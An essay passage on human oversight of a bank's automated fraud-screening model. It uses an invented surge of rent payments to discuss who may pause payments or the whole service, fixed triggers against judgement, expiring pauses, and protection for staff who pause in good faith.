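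One Thursday, a housing association writes to its tenants with new bank details for the rent. Fraudsters have sent some of the tenants a similar letter with a different account number. Between 5 p.m. and 7 p.m., the model holds 160 payments an hour. Of these, 90 are for the association's real account, 10 for the fraudulent one and 60 for other accounts. The total is four times the usual number, so the model stays on.

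By 5:15 p.m., 27 payments are waiting and the expected wait reaches 30 minutes. The shift lead sorts the queue, sees two new accounts with almost the same name, and sets aside every payment to either of them. She then calls the housing association on a number the bank already had. At 5:45 the association confirms which account is genuine. She releases about 60 rent payments and lets later ones through until midnight without a separate check.

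| At 7 p.m. | If reviewers take each payment in turn | If the shift lead sorts the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Payments waiting for a reviewer | 213 | 22 |
| Expected wait for the newest one | 4 hours | 24 minutes |

A reviewer had released one payment to the fraudulent account at 5:08, before anyone could see the pattern, so the shift lead asks the receiving bank to freeze the money. The other payments to that account stay on hold, and by noon on Friday staff have recorded the reason for each hold and notified the customers.

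Holding payments by default protected the money while the shift lead found out what was happening. If the bank had instead released any payment that waited more than 30 minutes, and nobody had sorted the queue, about 187 payments would have gone out unread. At the average rate for those two hours, about 15 would have been scams, with losses of nearly £14,000. Holding the 172 genuine payments cost about £3,400, at £20 each.

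The example is easy in one respect, because a single telephone call explained most of the surge. If the 320 payments had gone to 320 unrelated accounts, sorting them would have achieved nothing. The bank would have needed more reviewers on Friday morning to check every payment before the 4 p.m. default released it.

### Any employee or a named officer

The reason to let anyone pause is that the first person to notice a problem is often not the person in charge. A cashier may hear a customer repeat what a scammer posing as a bank investigator has just told her to say. If the cashier has to find a manager before pausing the transaction, the money may be gone. In Hawaii, a colleague took over the mouse when the officer at the terminal did not respond.

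One argument against giving every employee the authority to pause a service is that mistaken stops add up. If a bank has 2,000 employees and each wrongly stops the payment service once in twenty years, the service stops about twice a week. Shared authority can also make responsibility diffuse. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, and it is presumably greater with 2,000.

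The two positions conflict less if the playbook allows pauses of different sizes. A 30-minute hold on one payment does little damage if it turns out to be a mistake, so any employee can order one. Only the head of payment risk or her deputy can halt the whole service. At each level, one named person must also act when the trigger occurs, so people are less likely to assume that somebody else will. The drawback is that an employee who sees a disaster unfolding across the whole service still has to reach someone by telephone, so the bank needs to include that call in its drills.

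### A fixed rule or judgement

With a fixed rule, a tired reviewer doesn't have to weigh the consequences at 3 a.m. or defend her opinion to a senior colleague. The bank can test the rule in a drill and see afterwards whether people followed it. Knight's technicians would have been better off with a crude limit than with their own judgement.

But rules go out of date, and opponents learn them. If a bank holds only payments above £1,000, fraudsters will ask for £990. The FCA had to choose between the two approaches when it wrote its guidance on payment delays. Most firms that commented on the draft's list of risk factors wanted it changed or removed, because it omitted important types of fraud and might encourage banks to delay any payment that matched an item. Others supported the list because they feared that without it banks would delay too many legitimate payments. The FCA replaced the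 list with a description of how firms should approach the decision.

The regulator was writing for many different firms, whereas a single bank can revise its own rules every month. The playbook uses fixed rules as a minimum. A pause is compulsory when a trigger occurs, and a reviewer may also pause for a danger that the rules omit. Ending a pause requires a person's judgement, except at the legal deadlines. The system therefore favours stopping, which suits payments because a short hold usually does little harm, but the same arrangement could be dangerous for a ventilator or a car in traffic.

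### Pauses that expire

A pause with an end date forces somebody to reconsider it. People may also be readier to order a pause if they know it can't continue through neglect. Some pauses take something from a person who has done nothing wrong. Held money, for example, belongs to the customer, which is a good reason for the law to limit the hold to four business days.

On the other hand, a pause with a time limit can expire before the fault is fixed. If an engineer switches off a faulty system at 2 a.m. for four hours, it comes back on at 6, perhaps before the people who could find the fault have started work. Staff who disagree with a pause can also wait for it to run out instead of addressing the concern behind it.

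A pause that lasts until somebody lifts it avoids those problems, but it can become permanent by default. People get used to the fallback, and whoever must approve the restart has little to gain from taking the risk.

Whether a pause should expire automatically depends on which state would do more harm if everyone forgot about it. A forgotten hold on a payment harms the customer, so it should expire. If everyone forgets that a fraud model is broken, an automatic restart harms many customers, so that pause should last until someone lifts it. The playbook also requires the head of payment risk to decide each day whether to keep the model paused. If she misses a decision, the model stays off and her manager gets a call.

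### Protecting people who pause and are wrong

At the invented bank, 38 of the 40 payments held in an ordinary hour are genuine. On the evening of the surge, the shift lead was right to delay about 60 people's rent payments by up to 45 minutes.

The playbook therefore includes a written promise. The bank will treat a pause as made in good faith if the employee acted within her authority, either followed a trigger or recorded what worried her, and reported the pause promptly. Such a pause will not count against her pay, appraisal or speed targets, whatever the investigation later finds. The bank bears the cost and may not recover any of it from the employee.

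The promise does not cover someone who pauses a payment to settle a private quarrel or who hides a pause. An employee who repeatedly misreads the same trigger gets training, and the bank checks whether the trigger is badly written. Someone outside the payments department reviews disputed cases, because a manager with a target for fast payments has a reason to see every pause as a mistake.

Reviewers who release a payment in good faith need the same protection. If the bank forgave only mistaken holds, reviewers would be safest holding every payment until the last permitted minute. That would be unfair to customers and break the rule that a delay may last no longer than necessary. The protection should therefore also cover the reviewer who released a payment at 5:08, before the pattern was visible.

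Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats for failures that began with a system's designers or the organisation. A written promise will not prevent this if managers ignore it. The bank can check its records for signs of fear by comparing how often reviewers order pauses in the month before and after a colleague's pause proves to be an expensive mistake. If they order fewer pauses while the alerts stay much the same, they probably do not believe the promise.
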